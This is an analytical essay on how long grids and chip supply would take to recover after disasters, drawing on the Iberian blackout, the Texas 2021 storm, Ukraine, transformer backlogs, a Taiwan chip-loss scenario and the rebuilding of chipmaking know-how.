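Automatic systems then cut off customers as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of power, and cutting demand tends to raise voltage. Spain also had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to switch it on by hand and didn't have time. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, rejects some commentators' view that a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, was to blame. It quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

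The collapse left lines and power stations largely intact, and France and Morocco still had power, so the conditions for a restart were about as good as they could be. The timeline below draws mainly on ENTSO-E's first chronology (2025) and Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025). The Spanish demand figures come from *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025) and Red Eléctrica (2025).

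| Spanish time | Progress |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Both countries lose all grid power |
| 12:44 | First line from France is live |
| 13:04 | Link from Morocco is live |
| By 13:30 | Several Spanish hydro plants have begun black starts |
| 15:30 | Eight islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 | First Portuguese black-start plant succeeds |
| 17:26 | Second Portuguese plant succeeds |
| 18:36 | First line from Spain to Portugal is live |
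| 23:00 | Spain is supplying about 51% of its demand |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | Spain is supplying 99.95% of its demand |

France sent up to 2,000 megawatts and Morocco 900. Together that was only about 11% of the demand Spain had lost, but a live line from a neighbour also provides a steady frequency that a large grid already maintains. Operators can therefore extend supply outwards without having to keep a small generator stable. Restart attempts failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas, and operators had to restore supply there with power from neighbouring zones.

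Portugal is a better guide to what an isolated country would face. Spain began with its neighbours' lines and added black starts, while Portugal began with black starts and got help from Spain later, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). Portugal relied on two plants, a dam at Castelo de Bode and a gas plant at Tapada do Outeiro. After failed attempts, the dam took more than three and a half hours to start and the gas plant almost five. Progress was then quick. *Only 4 substations to be connected at 10:00 p.m* (2025), a notice from the Portuguese operator REN, reports that 85 of 89 substations were live by 22:00, or 23:00 in Spain.

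The four nuclear reactors running in Spain at the time shut down safely and used emergency generators for cooling, so they did not help restore power. Gas plants raised their output to about 12,000 megawatts and supplied much of the electricity, and hydro plants with reservoirs supplied much of the rest.

The restart also took a lot of people. *Zero power on the grid. Now what?*, Ortiz Noval's account from the distribution company e-distribución, reports that almost 90 control-room technicians and about 750 field staff carried out some 25,500 operations to reconnect 10.6 million customers. They began with blocks of 25 or 50 megawatts. In Portugal the first blocks were only about 5 megawatts, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*. The grid in part of southern Spain collapsed again and had to restart from nothing, and crews had to visit substations there that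 had lost their remote links.

The national operators' own phone systems kept working, but distribution companies and power stations lost voice communications, which slowed the restart. The expert panel recommended that these companies and stations have at least 24 hours of communications that don't depend on public networks. That would have covered the whole Iberian restart, but it would not cover one lasting several days.

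After Venezuela's grid failed in March 2019, repeated attempts to restart it failed, and much of the country had no power for most of a week. Without power from neighbouring grids, an intact, well-staffed grid with plenty of hydropower could probably restart within a few days. A country with few black-start plants, poor maintenance or little fuel could take weeks.

### Texas, February 2021

Texas, which has its own grid with only weak links to the rest of the country, came close to having to restart it in February 2021. During a severe winter storm, ice and fuel shortages disabled power stations as people turned up their heating. The operator, ERCOT, began ordering cuts in demand at 1:20 am on 15 February, but stations kept failing, and the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz, against the normal 60, for 4 minutes and 23 seconds (S&P Global, 2021). More generators would have disconnected themselves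 after nine minutes at that level, a margin of 4 minutes and 37 seconds that ERCOT (2021) had to explain to Congress.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, avoided a total blackout by imposing a very large partial one. At the peak it cut off 23,418 megawatts of demand, the largest such cut in US history according to FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021). Over two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable, equal to nearly half of the state's record winter demand.

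Had the grid collapsed, many of the plants meant to restart it would have been in trouble too. Texas had 13 main black-start units and 15 alternates, and there are three different counts of how many had problems:

- Bill Magness, then head of ERCOT, told its board that six of the 13 main units had outages, lasting from 4 to 127 hours, as Texas Public Radio's *If The Texas Power Grid Had Gone Down* (2021) recounts.
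- A Wall Street Journal report carried by Energy Bulletin found trouble at nine of the main units and six of the alternates.
- The federal inquiry, as quoted by KVUE, found that 82% of the 28 units had an outage, ran at reduced output or failed to start at some point.

The inquiry's figure is the highest partly because it includes units running at reduced output. None of the counts shows how many units would have failed at 1:55 in the morning, when it would have mattered, because some were out for only a few hours. A restart can succeed without every unit, but it needs working ones in the right places, and the cold that nearly brought down the grid was also disabling these units.

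Fuel made this worse, because most of the units run on natural gas, and gas producers and pipelines usually need electricity, as FERC's joint study *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) warned. EUCI's *Coordination of Texas electric and natural gas sectors key* adds that the investigators found gas and electricity companies did not share enough information about which gas equipment was working. A restart plan could therefore depend on a plant whose pipeline had no pressure. Magness thought a black start could have taken weeks, or longer in bad conditions. That was an expert's judgement rather than a calculation, but it is plausible for a frozen grid with damaged plants and little outside help.

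### Keeping a damaged grid partly running in Ukraine

Ukraine has had to restart and repair its grid at the same time. Russia began systematic missile and drone attacks on it in October 2022, at first mainly targeting substations and later also power stations. On 23 November 2022, strikes disconnected every nuclear plant in the country and cut power to most customers. Operators reconnected the plants over the next two days.

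For most of the war since then, the grid has supplied less power than people want. Operators ration it by switching off districts in turn, often on a published timetable, while trying to keep hospitals and waterworks supplied. Repair crews route power around broken substations, salvage parts from damaged equipment for repairs, and protect transformers with concrete shelters and walls of stone-filled cages. In spring 2024 alone, attacks knocked out about 9,000 megawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of what the country needs at its winter peak, but most of the grid still carried power that summer.

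Outside help has been essential. Ukraine connected its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022, and by the end of 2024 it could import about 2,100 megawatts. Other countries have sent thousands of generators and pieces of grid equipment, but large transformers have to match the network's voltage. Much of Ukraine's network runs at 330,000 volts, while western Europe mostly uses 400,000 and 220,000. Lithuania's Soviet-built grid also uses 330,000 volts, so the old transformers it donated fitted.

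A grid in this state has little margin left. In January 2026, the government declared an energy emergency after attacks during severe frost left much of Kyiv without heating. On 31 January, two important lines, one of them between Romania and Moldova, failed almost simultaneously, and the resulting cascade stopped Kyiv's metro. Still, more than three years of bombardment had not caused a permanent national blackout. A damaged grid can keep supplying some of its customers for years if it has crews, some working power stations and a supply of parts, which would be the hardest of the three to get in a global outage.

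### The wait for large transformers

A large power transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes. Power stations need them to raise the voltage for long-distance lines, and cities need them to lower it. According to CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for the industry, manufacturers build each one to a particular project's requirements and test it individually. Workers wind much of the copper by hand, and special rail wagons or road trailers carry the finished machine. A spare with the wrong voltages is usually useless, and one that is slightly too big may not fit on the existing foundation.

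The wait for a new transformer has grown sharply. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, reports that the average wait rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024. By mid-2025 the average was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 for the type that connects power stations to the grid, according to Power Magazine. By May 2026 the largest units could take four years, according to pv magazine. US demand for power-station transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, partly because of new data centres, and supply has not kept up. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the United States would be 30% short of power transformers in 2025.

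Most of the wait in these figures is time spent in a queue behind other customers, though they are often quoted as the time it would take to recover from a disaster. Governments could put emergency orders first and postpone data centres. The 50-week wait of 2021, before the present shortage, is a better guide to how quickly a factory could deliver an urgent order. A factory might be faster with a design it had built before, and it could also divert nearly finished transformers to any site they suited.

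Utilities keep spare transformers, but they generally plan for one or two failures at a time. They rarely publish how many spares they have, so nobody outside the industry can say what share of the world's transformers could be replaced at once. Manufacturers are expanding capacity in the United States, Mexico and South Korea, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). But new factories need trained winders and a special magnetic steel that only a few companies make, so capacity could not double in a few months.

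### Could losing nine substations black out the United States?

In March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported on an unpublished 2013 FERC analysis, which found that losing nine of roughly 55,000 US substations on a very hot day could cause a coast-to-coast blackout. Christopher Cox's *The Blackout That Could Devastate America* (The New York Times, August 2026) brought the analysis to a new audience. According to its summary, "the blackout could last years" if enough transformers fail.

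The analysis used a power-flow model, which calculates how much power each line carries for a given pattern of supply and demand. Removing a substation shifts its power to other lines. If that overloads them, they disconnect and shift the power again, and the calculation continues until the grid settles or collapses.

Such a model can show whether a blackout would occur, but not how long repairs would take. The commonly cited duration of 18 months came from an internal FERC memo that the Journal also quoted. The memo assumed that attackers destroyed a transformer factory as well. Later accounts have merged the memo's estimate with the model's result. The lifestyle site FODMAP Everyday, for example, presents 18 months as the result of the power-flow analysis, whereas The Verge Today's *Small attacks on nine substations could cause a national blackout*, a copy of a 2014 news story, gives the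 duration only as months.

There are good reasons to doubt even the national blackout. The continental United States has three largely separate grids (Fortune, 2026), so a collapse in one doesn't automatically spread to the others, and the nine losses would have to bring down all three. The analysis also assumed a very hot day, when lines have little room for extra power. Operators might stop a cascade by cutting off customers, as they did in Texas, but FERC kept the details secret, so outsiders can't check how the model treated this. After the 2013 sniper attack in California, operators rerouted power around the disabled transformers and avoided a major blackout.

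But that was one substation in mild weather, and an attacker who knew the grid would choose more important ones. The Iberian collapse also happened too fast for anyone to intervene. An attack on a few well-chosen substations could therefore plausibly cause a very large blackout.

Eighteen months without power everywhere is much harder to believe. Nearly all substations and power stations would be undamaged, so operators could black-start islands of the grid around the gaps. If each of the nine substations lost ten large transformers, the country would need 90 replacements. The United States bought about 750 in 2019, mostly from abroad, so 90 is about six weeks' worth of purchases. Getting 90 that matched the lost ones would be harder and might well take a year. Some areas could suffer badly until then. When Hurricane Ida knocked out all eight transmission lines into New Orleans in 2021, the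 city had no normal grid power even though most of the country's grid was working. The nine-substation scenario would most likely cause days or weeks of widespread blackout, followed by many months of rationing in the worst-hit places.

### How long would the queue be?

If a disaster destroyed transformers all over the world, factory output would matter more. A simple estimate of the time needed to replace them all is:

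Years = delay before production starts + share of transformers lost ÷ share made each year

There is no reliable public count of the world's large transformers. They last around 40 years, so factories must make at least 2.5% of the total each year to replace old ones. The table assumes they make 4%, because grids are also growing. It also assumes that every new transformer is used to repair the grid and that there are no spares.

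| Share lost | Factories at full output | Factories at half output | No output for a year, then half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 months | 6 months | 1.5 years |
| 10% | 2.5 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| 50% | 12.5 years | 25 years | 26 years |

The first row is the most relevant to solar storms, since even an extreme storm would probably leave few people without power for long. None of the more likely causes of an outage would destroy half the world's transformers.

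The times in the table are for replacing the last transformer, and most customers would get power back much sooner. Engineers would install the first replacements where they reconnected the most people, put more load on surviving transformers, and rewind some of the damaged ones. Factories would also expand, and if output grew by 20% a year, replacing half the world's transformers would take about 6.5 years instead of 12.5. But the estimate is too optimistic in one respect, because it treats transformers as interchangeable and ignores the months needed to design, test and move each one.

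A transformer factory could run its cranes, drying ovens and test hall on a small hydro plant or a group of large generators, and operators could build one of the first islands around it. If the factories had no power, the delay could in principle go on forever, because they make the parts needed to repair the grid. The steel mills and copper refineries that supply them use far more electricity, so the factories might use up their stock of materials and be unable to replace it. Governments would have to give the mills and refineries scarce power while nearby homes still had none.

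That would work after a power loss. In an electronics loss, the factory's ovens and test equipment might need new controllers before it could make anything, and the grid might need them too. The protective relays that EPRI found vulnerable to a nuclear pulse are much easier to ship than a transformer, but a grid has huge numbers of them, and without them a single fault could destroy the surviving equipment. Crews could run a few simple lines with old mechanical relays and manual switching, but they would need new electronics, and therefore chips, to restore the rest.

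## What if no new chips could be made?

If every chip factory stopped tomorrow and existing devices kept working, carmakers and electronics companies would use up their stocks of chips within weeks or months and then halt their assembly lines. Most people would notice little until their own equipment began to fail.

It would be hard to stop every chip factory without also destroying devices. *The chip landscape* (2025) by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covers almost 1,200 working factories. No single earthquake, war or embargo would close them all. A large partial loss of production is much easier to imagine, because a few places make most of the world's supply of certain chips.

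### Who makes which chips?

Fabs make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that usually hold hundreds of chips each. The industry names each generation of chips by a length in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and smaller numbers mean newer chips with more switches in the same area. The table gives the OECD's figures for September 2025 in millions of wafers a month, converted to a standard wafer size of 8 inches.

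| Type of chip | Typical job | Largest producers | Fabs able to make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (under 20 nm) | Processors in phones and data centres | Taiwan 1.55, United States 0.84, China 0.39 | 48 |
| Mature logic (20 nm and above) | Small computers in cars, appliances and machines | China 4.23, Taiwan 2.48, Japan 1.24 | 244 |
| Analog | Reading sensors, regulating voltage | China 3.64, Taiwan 2.09, United States 1.90 | 345 |
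| Power and discrete | Switching the current in motors and chargers | China 6.28, Taiwan 2.42, Japan 1.60 | 475 |
| Commodity memory | Working memory and storage in computers | South Korea 4.58, China 2.37, Japan 2.21 | 79 |
| Specialty memory | Storing programs in cars and industrial equipment | Taiwan 1.18, China 0.92, United States 0.67 | 72 |

A fab that can make several types of chip counts in full under each, so the rows overlap. The OECD also warns that its data on chip types are incomplete, which makes these figures rough.

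Cars, pumps and grids depend mostly on older kinds of chip. In the electronic drive of a water pump, for example, a microcontroller (a small computer on one chip) sets the motor's speed, an analog chip reads the pressure sensor, and power transistors switch the motor's current. Many microcontrollers come from the 22 to 90 nanometre generations, and many power chips from generations of 180 nanometres or more, which fabs introduced in the 1990s. Losing Taiwan's fabs would therefore do the most harm to phones and data centres, while losing China's would do more harm to ordinary machinery.

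Published figures for Taiwan's share of the newest chips vary widely. *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation (Mickle, February 2026), puts it at 90% of high-end chips. Bloomberg Economics (2026) uses 62% for the most advanced logic chips, based on capacity in 2024. The OECD's average fab size implies about 45% for everything under 20 nanometres (1.55 million of roughly 3.5 million wafers). The share is higher under narrower definitions of "advanced", and it has changed as other countries have built fabs. For older chips, Mickle and Bloomberg Economics both put Taiwan's share at about a third.

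### What have shortages shown?

A chip shortage held up car production in 2021. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders when sales collapsed early in the pandemic, and by the time buyers returned, chip factories had promised the capacity to makers of laptops and phones. According to S&P Global Mobility's *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023), the shortage reduced production by more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, about 11% of what the industry built in 2019, and by another 3 million in 2022. The wait for chips grew from three or four months to a year or longer.

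An average car contained about $500 worth of chips in 2020, so the chips for the 9.5 million unbuilt cars would have cost less than $5 billion. At an assumed $25,000 per car, the lost sales came to almost $240 billion, about fifty times as much. The true ratio was probably higher, because many of those cars lacked only a few chips. Carmakers could substitute almost nothing for the missing chips, so the elasticity of substitution was near zero.

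The shortage was mainly in older types of chips, such as microcontrollers and analog chips. Chipmakers put most of their investment into newer generations, so they had little spare capacity for the older ones. Carmakers adapted by leaving out features such as heated seats, redesigning parts around whatever chips they could get, and saving chips for their most profitable models. Motor Finance's *Chip crisis* points out that expensive cars also use more chips, so the industry probably built fewer cars than it could have.

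S&P Global Mobility had expected the first year with 100 million vehicles as early as 2022, but by 2023 it did not expect one until after 2030. The acute chip shortage lasted about two years and was only one of several causes of the delay, but the industry ended up most of a decade behind its former trend.

In 2025, a dispute over one company had similar effects on a smaller scale. In late September, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. Nexperia makes simple parts such as single transistors, which often cost a few cents. S&P Global (2025) estimated that Nexperia had about 5% of the car market for such parts by revenue, and a much larger share by number of chips.

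Within about a month, Honda had halved output at a plant in Ontario, according to Caixin Global's *China Netherlands tussle over Nexperia threatens global auto supply chain* (2025). It also stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, according to Transport Topics' *Honda's Profit Slips as Trump's Tariffs Take Toll*. China soon let exports resume, but the trade site SemiMedia reports that Honda still expected the shortage to reduce its North American sales by about 110,000 vehicles and its profit by about 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion).

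Chip factories are still running in 2026, but memory chips are short because AI data centres are buying them up. Counterpoint Research estimates that phone shipments between July and September were 20% lower than a year earlier and the lowest for that quarter since 2012 (Rojas, 2026, *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*). The research company IDC forecasts that shipments will fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027 (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*), which would leave them 25% below their 2025 level. Phone makers have already cut their shipment targets for 2027 (Jie, 2026, *Smartphone makers cut 2027 shipment targets as memory tightens*).

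Carmakers have fared better so far. In July, *AI-driven chip price increases put automakers on alert as shortages stay limited* (Huang, 2026) reported higher chip prices and tighter allocations but stable car production. By November, Nexperia's interim chief executive was calling the company's supply "totally oversubscribed", according to *AI Demand Strains Capacity for Some Automotive Chips, Executives Warn* (EconoTimes, 2026).

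A one-fifth fall in phone shipments has not caused a comparable fall in phone use, because people can keep their old phones. In the 2026 shortage, price decides who gets scarce chips, so they go to whoever can pay most. A government trying to keep waterworks running would want a different order of priority.

### What would losing Taiwan cost?

Taiwan's output is the largest loss of chips for which economists have made detailed estimates. The main ones measure different things.

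| Estimate | Event | Loss | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group and the US industry association, 2021 | No output from Taiwan's contract chipmakers for a year | $490 billion in revenue for makers of electronic devices | Leaves out the wider economy |
| McKinsey for the same association, 2022 | No chips from Taiwan | 11% of US output, 16% of China's | Confidential |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Blockade for a year | 5.3% of world GDP, 3.2% of US GDP, 8.9% of China's | Output falls 60% for advanced electronics and 30% for cars and other chip users |
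| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War between the United States and China for a year | 9.6% of world GDP, 6.6% of US GDP, 11% of China's | Outside China, output falls 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for other chip users; US–China trade stops; markets panic |

The first estimate comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021). Mickle revealed the second, which the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned for its members. The association never published it, so outsiders can't check why its figure for the United States is more than three times Bloomberg's figure for a blockade.

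Bloomberg Economics assumes that production in each industry falls by the same proportion as its supply of chips. For the blockade, that means 30% fewer cars, although Taiwan supplies only about 18% of carmakers' chips by its own count. The assumption could be too pessimistic, since carmakers would look for other suppliers, or too optimistic, since a single missing chip can leave a car unfinished. The Nexperia dispute shows how easily a small supplier can stop a plant.

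People most often quote the war figure of $10.6 trillion, but much of it has nothing to do with chips. It includes closed ports, lost trade between the United States and China, and a financial shock as large as the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Bloomberg's earlier estimate, in The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 trillion cost of war over Taiwan*, was almost as high, even though it assumed that advanced electronics would fall by 85% instead of 75%. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) gives similar percentages but takes them from Bloomberg, so it adds no independent support.

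Estimates of how long chip stocks would last also differ. Bloomberg Economics expects them to run out within weeks, while McKinsey thought many of the biggest US technology companies could carry on for several months. Both could be right, since large companies can afford bigger stocks than small suppliers. But an assembly line stops as soon as one of its suppliers runs out.

The closest published estimate for the loss of all new chips is Bloomberg's extreme war scenario, in which every industry that builds chips into its products shuts down and world GDP falls by more than 15%. Those industries directly produce 5.3% of the world's output, so the rest of the loss comes from their suppliers, lost trade and financial panic. A sudden end to chipmaking might therefore reduce world output by somewhere between 5% and 15% in the first year. That would be a severe recession, but the loss would be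 much smaller than the 60–70% that older estimates imply for a complete American blackout, because nearly every existing machine would still work.

### How long would existing devices last?

A simple model assumes that the same fraction of the surviving devices fails each year. If that fraction is f, the share still working after t years is:

S = (1 − f)^t

If a fraction f of devices fails each year, half remain after ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − f) years, which is 13.5 years at a failure rate of 5%. The rates in the table are illustrative, because real rates differ greatly between, for example, a cheap phone and a power station's controller.

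| Devices failing each year | Half remain after | Share left after 10 years | One tenth remain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 82% | 114 years |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 60% | 45 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 35% | 22 years |
| 15% | 4.3 years | 20% | 14 years |

The first years would probably go better than the table suggests, because people throw away many devices that still work. Later years could go worse, because capacitors dry out, solder cracks, and the memory that holds a controller's program can lose its data after ten or twenty years unless someone rewrites it. Equipment that companies bought at the same time would also tend to wear out together.

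Even a low failure rate would cause problems for a plant that needs many parts working at once. If 5% of controllers failed each year, a waterworks with 20 of them would lose one a year on average and have a 36% chance of getting through a year without a failure (0.95²⁰). It would need about ten spares to run for ten years, or about thirty if the annual failure rate were 15%.

#### Salvage

Most broken devices still contain good chips. A phone with a cracked screen has a working processor, and a dead power supply often needs only a new capacitor, which factories can make without a chip fab. If technicians could revive half of the devices that failed, a 5% annual failure rate would fall to 2.5%, and the half-life of the devices would double to about 27 years. The US Air Force ran part of its nuclear command network on 1970s computers with 8-inch floppy disks until 2019, and kept them working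 by having technicians repair the circuit boards by hand.

Salvage works best for standard parts. A power transistor from a washing machine might work in a pump drive after some testing. A microcontroller is harder to reuse, because it may contain a locked program, have the wrong connections or be soldered so firmly that removing it ruins it. Chips in cars and industrial machines also have to survive heat, cold and vibration that would destroy a laptop chip. Engineers would often do better to reuse a whole controller than to remove its chips.

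#### Rationing

The last column of the table shows how long rationing could delay a shortage. Suppose essential services needed only a tenth of the world's general-purpose computers, and computers could be moved freely to wherever people needed them. With a failure rate of 5% a year, the world would take 45 years to run short. Even at 15%, it would take 14 years. Specialised equipment has no similar reserve, because a hospital can use a laptop taken from an accountant, but a power station can't get a spare controller from someone's home.

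Governments would presumably protect grid controls, waterworks, hospitals, phone networks, and the factories that make food and medicine. They should also protect the equipment for making chips, since everything else eventually depends on it. People could share computers, keep phones for a decade and do without new games consoles and televisions. Data centres would be a harder choice, because the same building often runs payments and hospital records as well as advertising, though some mostly serve advertising.

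Many controls could also go back to simpler technology. Before microcontrollers, engineers ran pumps with float switches and relays, and kept turbines at a steady speed with spinning weights. Factories could make these devices again. The older controls would waste more energy and need more staff, but converting a waterworks to them would free its chips for equipment with no mechanical substitute, such as hospital scanners.

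### Why do chip factories need chips?

To make a chip, workers coat a polished silicon wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist and project a pattern onto it through a mask. They wash away part of the coating, then etch the exposed surface or add small amounts of other elements to change how the silicon conducts. They repeat this dozens of times to build the circuit layer by layer. A modern chip takes two or three months to make, and a single bad step can ruin the wafer.

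Varas and colleagues count as many as 300 inputs and more than 50 classes of equipment in chipmaking. Most of the equipment itself contains control chips. Engineers also need computers to design the chips and draw the masks, and the plants that purify silicon, gases and acids use electronic sensors to keep contamination to a few parts per billion. If all electronics vanished, each of these industries would need another to restart first.

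Many steps in chip production depend on a few suppliers. In 2021, three US-based companies had 85% of the market for chip-design software, and Japanese companies had over 90% of the market for equipment that processes photoresist. C4F6, a gas used to etch memory chips, had sales of only about $250 million a year, mostly from suppliers in Japan, Russia and South Korea. Varas and colleagues estimate that losing any one of these countries' supply could cost makers of one type of memory $10–18 billion in sales, because a factory calibrated for C4F6 cannot switch to another gas. Bringing new supply into production might take two or three years.

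Fabs also need very steady power. In December 2020, a one-hour outage at a memory fab in Taiwan affected 10% of the world's supply of DRAM, the working memory in computers. Taiwan's main chipmaking district closed for six days after an earthquake in 1999, and memory prices tripled. The winter storm that nearly brought down the Texas grid in 2021 cut power to fabs there and worsened the car-chip shortage. A newly restored grid that still rationed power by district would be poorly suited to chipmaking, unless the fab had its own power station.

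If only the supply of new chips were lost, the need for chips to make chips would be a manageable problem. Chipmaking needs many kinds of chips but only a tiny share of the world's total, so governments could keep its machines running for years on spare and salvaged parts. The need would become a serious obstacle after a worldwide loss of electronics, when the design computers, purification plants and fab equipment might all be broken at once.

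### Rebuilding when some fabs survive

A new chip factory takes about three to five years from decision to production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, which makes older generations of chips, took less than three years from the start of construction in April 2022 to volume production in December 2024. Crews in Kumamoto worked around the clock, and the area already had suppliers and experienced workers.

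Varas and colleagues estimated that the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace all of Taiwan's contract chipmakers. That figure is probably too low now, because a single leading-edge fab can cost more than $30 billion, according to Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*. Chatham House expects alternative sources of supply to take decades, but its forecast is based on what Europe could fund and attract in peacetime. In an emergency, governments could ignore some of the costs that make companies reluctant to leave Taiwan.

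The supply of chipmaking equipment would limit how fast the world could replace lost fabs. *300mm Fab Outlook* (2026), from the trade association SEMI, projects that world capacity for the largest wafers will grow by about 8% a year between 2027 and 2029. If toolmakers could sustain that rate and all their output went into replacing lost fabs, it would take about four years to replace Taiwan's 31% share of less advanced capacity and about eight to replace its 62% share of the most advanced. A crash programme might be faster, but toolmakers buy parts from the same damaged supply chain.

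Production of older types of chip would resume first, because hundreds of fabs in many countries can make them. The OECD finds that about three quarters of the fabs that can make mature logic chips can also make other types, so a fab could switch from toy controllers to pump controllers. But 96% of advanced logic fabs make only advanced logic.

The machines for older chips are simpler too. Chip generations of about 40 nanometres and below need lithography machines that project the pattern through a film of water. At 5 nanometres and below, fabs need machines that make extreme ultraviolet light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these. A grid operator could do without them, because hardly anything in a substation uses chips that advanced.

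### Rebuilding when only people and designs survive

If every chip factory were lost, experienced engineers would still know which processes worked, and they could start with an early one. In 1971 Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had about 2,300 switches with features 10,000 nanometres wide. Workers cut the patterns for its masks by hand from sheets of red plastic film. The industry once made chips with no computer as powerful as a modern doorbell's, so it could start again even after a complete loss of electronics.

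The steps after that took the industry half a century the first time. The table shows how long they would take at two or four times that speed, starting from when people could again make a chip like the 4004.

| Stage | First reached | Years after 1971 | Twice as fast | Four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple microcontroller, such as Intel's 8051 | 1980 | 9 | 4.5 years | 2 years |
| 65 nm, still common in microcontrollers and radio chips | 2005 | 34 | 17 years | 8.5 years |
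| 5 nm, for phones and AI | 2020 | 49 | 24.5 years | 12 years |

The first row matters most for the grid and water supply. A chip like the 8051 can run a pump or a protective relay, and manufacturers still sell versions of it. The fourfold speed-up is a guess, and whether it is realistic depends on how much of chipmaking people can learn from documents rather than by doing it.

### How much of the know-how is unwritten?

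Sociologists distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be written down and copied, from tacit knowledge, which has not been written down and perhaps cannot be. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes these definitions from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied how nuclear weapons designers work. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that physicists expected the first atomic bomb to be easy to design once they had the uranium or plutonium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because the task would be too simple. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

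MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that much of this skill passes from person to person. If designers stopped training successors, they argued, nuclear weapons could in a sense become uninvented, and later generations would have to reinvent parts of them even if they had the old documents.

The US government faced a similar problem with Fogbank, a secret material in the W76 nuclear warhead. It made Fogbank in the 1980s, demolished the plant in the 1990s, and later needed more Fogbank to refurbish the warheads. According to The Herald, an official audit, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), found that the responsible agency "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". The agency had kept few records, and almost all the experts had retired or left.

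Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as well as they could, but the material came out wrong. They eventually traced the problem to an impurity that had been present in the original ingredients but was missing from the cleaner modern ones. The workers of the 1980s had never realised that the material depended on it. Los Alamos explained this in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", an article cited in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*.

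Critics disagree about what the episode proves. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames bad management and quotes the audit's finding that the agency had handled a known risk poorly, at a cost of $69 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* notes doubts that Fogbank revealed any broad loss of expertise. In answers that the Center reproduced, the agency called such difficulties normal for a new production line and said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

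Both readings seem partly right. Better records would have helped, but they could not have included the role of an impurity that nobody had noticed. The engineers did succeed, with ample money, modern instruments and old samples for comparison. Fogbank is therefore good evidence that losing know-how causes delays, but not that the loss is permanent.

Chipmakers take unwritten know-how seriously. Under Intel's Copy Exactly policy, a new fab for an existing process matches the original plant down to details such as the length of pipes, because engineers cannot be sure which details affect the chips. TSMC had complete designs, money and working fabs to imitate when it built in Arizona, but still delayed production and brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan because it could not find enough skilled workers locally.

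#### Would a second attempt be faster?

The case for a fast recovery is that rebuilders would already know what is possible, whereas the first inventors had to find out. They could skip technologies that failed and avoid problems that have since been solved. In the early 1960s, for example, the type of transistor now used in nearly all chips was unreliable, and researchers took about five years to trace the problem to small amounts of sodium, which is found in salt and sweat. Any textbook on chipmaking now covers this. Rebuilders would also have billions of old chips to examine under microscopes. If they still had working computers, they could use them to design new chips.

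Historical evidence supports this argument only moderately. The United States took about three years to build an atomic bomb. Britain took almost six from its decision in 1947, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union took about four after 1945 with the help of stolen designs. Both had far less money than the Americans and spent much of the time producing uranium and plutonium, so the comparison understates what they gained from knowing the answer. Soviet engineers copied Western chips such as Intel's 8080 processor for years, but Soviet industry stayed behind because it struggled to produce chips reliably in large numbers.

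Already knowing how chips are made would probably save more time in design than in production. A chip factory is useful only if enough of the chips on each wafer work. Engineers raise this share, called the yield, by tracking down one source of defects after another. Books can suggest where to look, but the defects in a new factory depend on its machines, chemicals and dust.

With experienced staff, intact universities and enough power, engineers could probably make very simple chips within one to three years of losing every fab, and useful microcontrollers within about five to ten. Matching today's most advanced chips would probably take 15 to 30 years. These are judgements based on the evidence above, and the upper ends could easily be too low if the companies that make lenses, lasers and pure chemicals also had to start again.

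### Rebuilding when neither survives

Without chip factories or experienced staff, people would have to start with books, old chips and whatever equipment they could adapt. Sam Zeloof, an American student, made chips on his own in his parents' garage in New Jersey, using second-hand laboratory equipment and a modified projector that shone patterns through a microscope. His first chip, made in 2018, had six transistors. His second, made in 2021, had about 100, with features 10,000 nanometres wide, like those of Intel's 4004.

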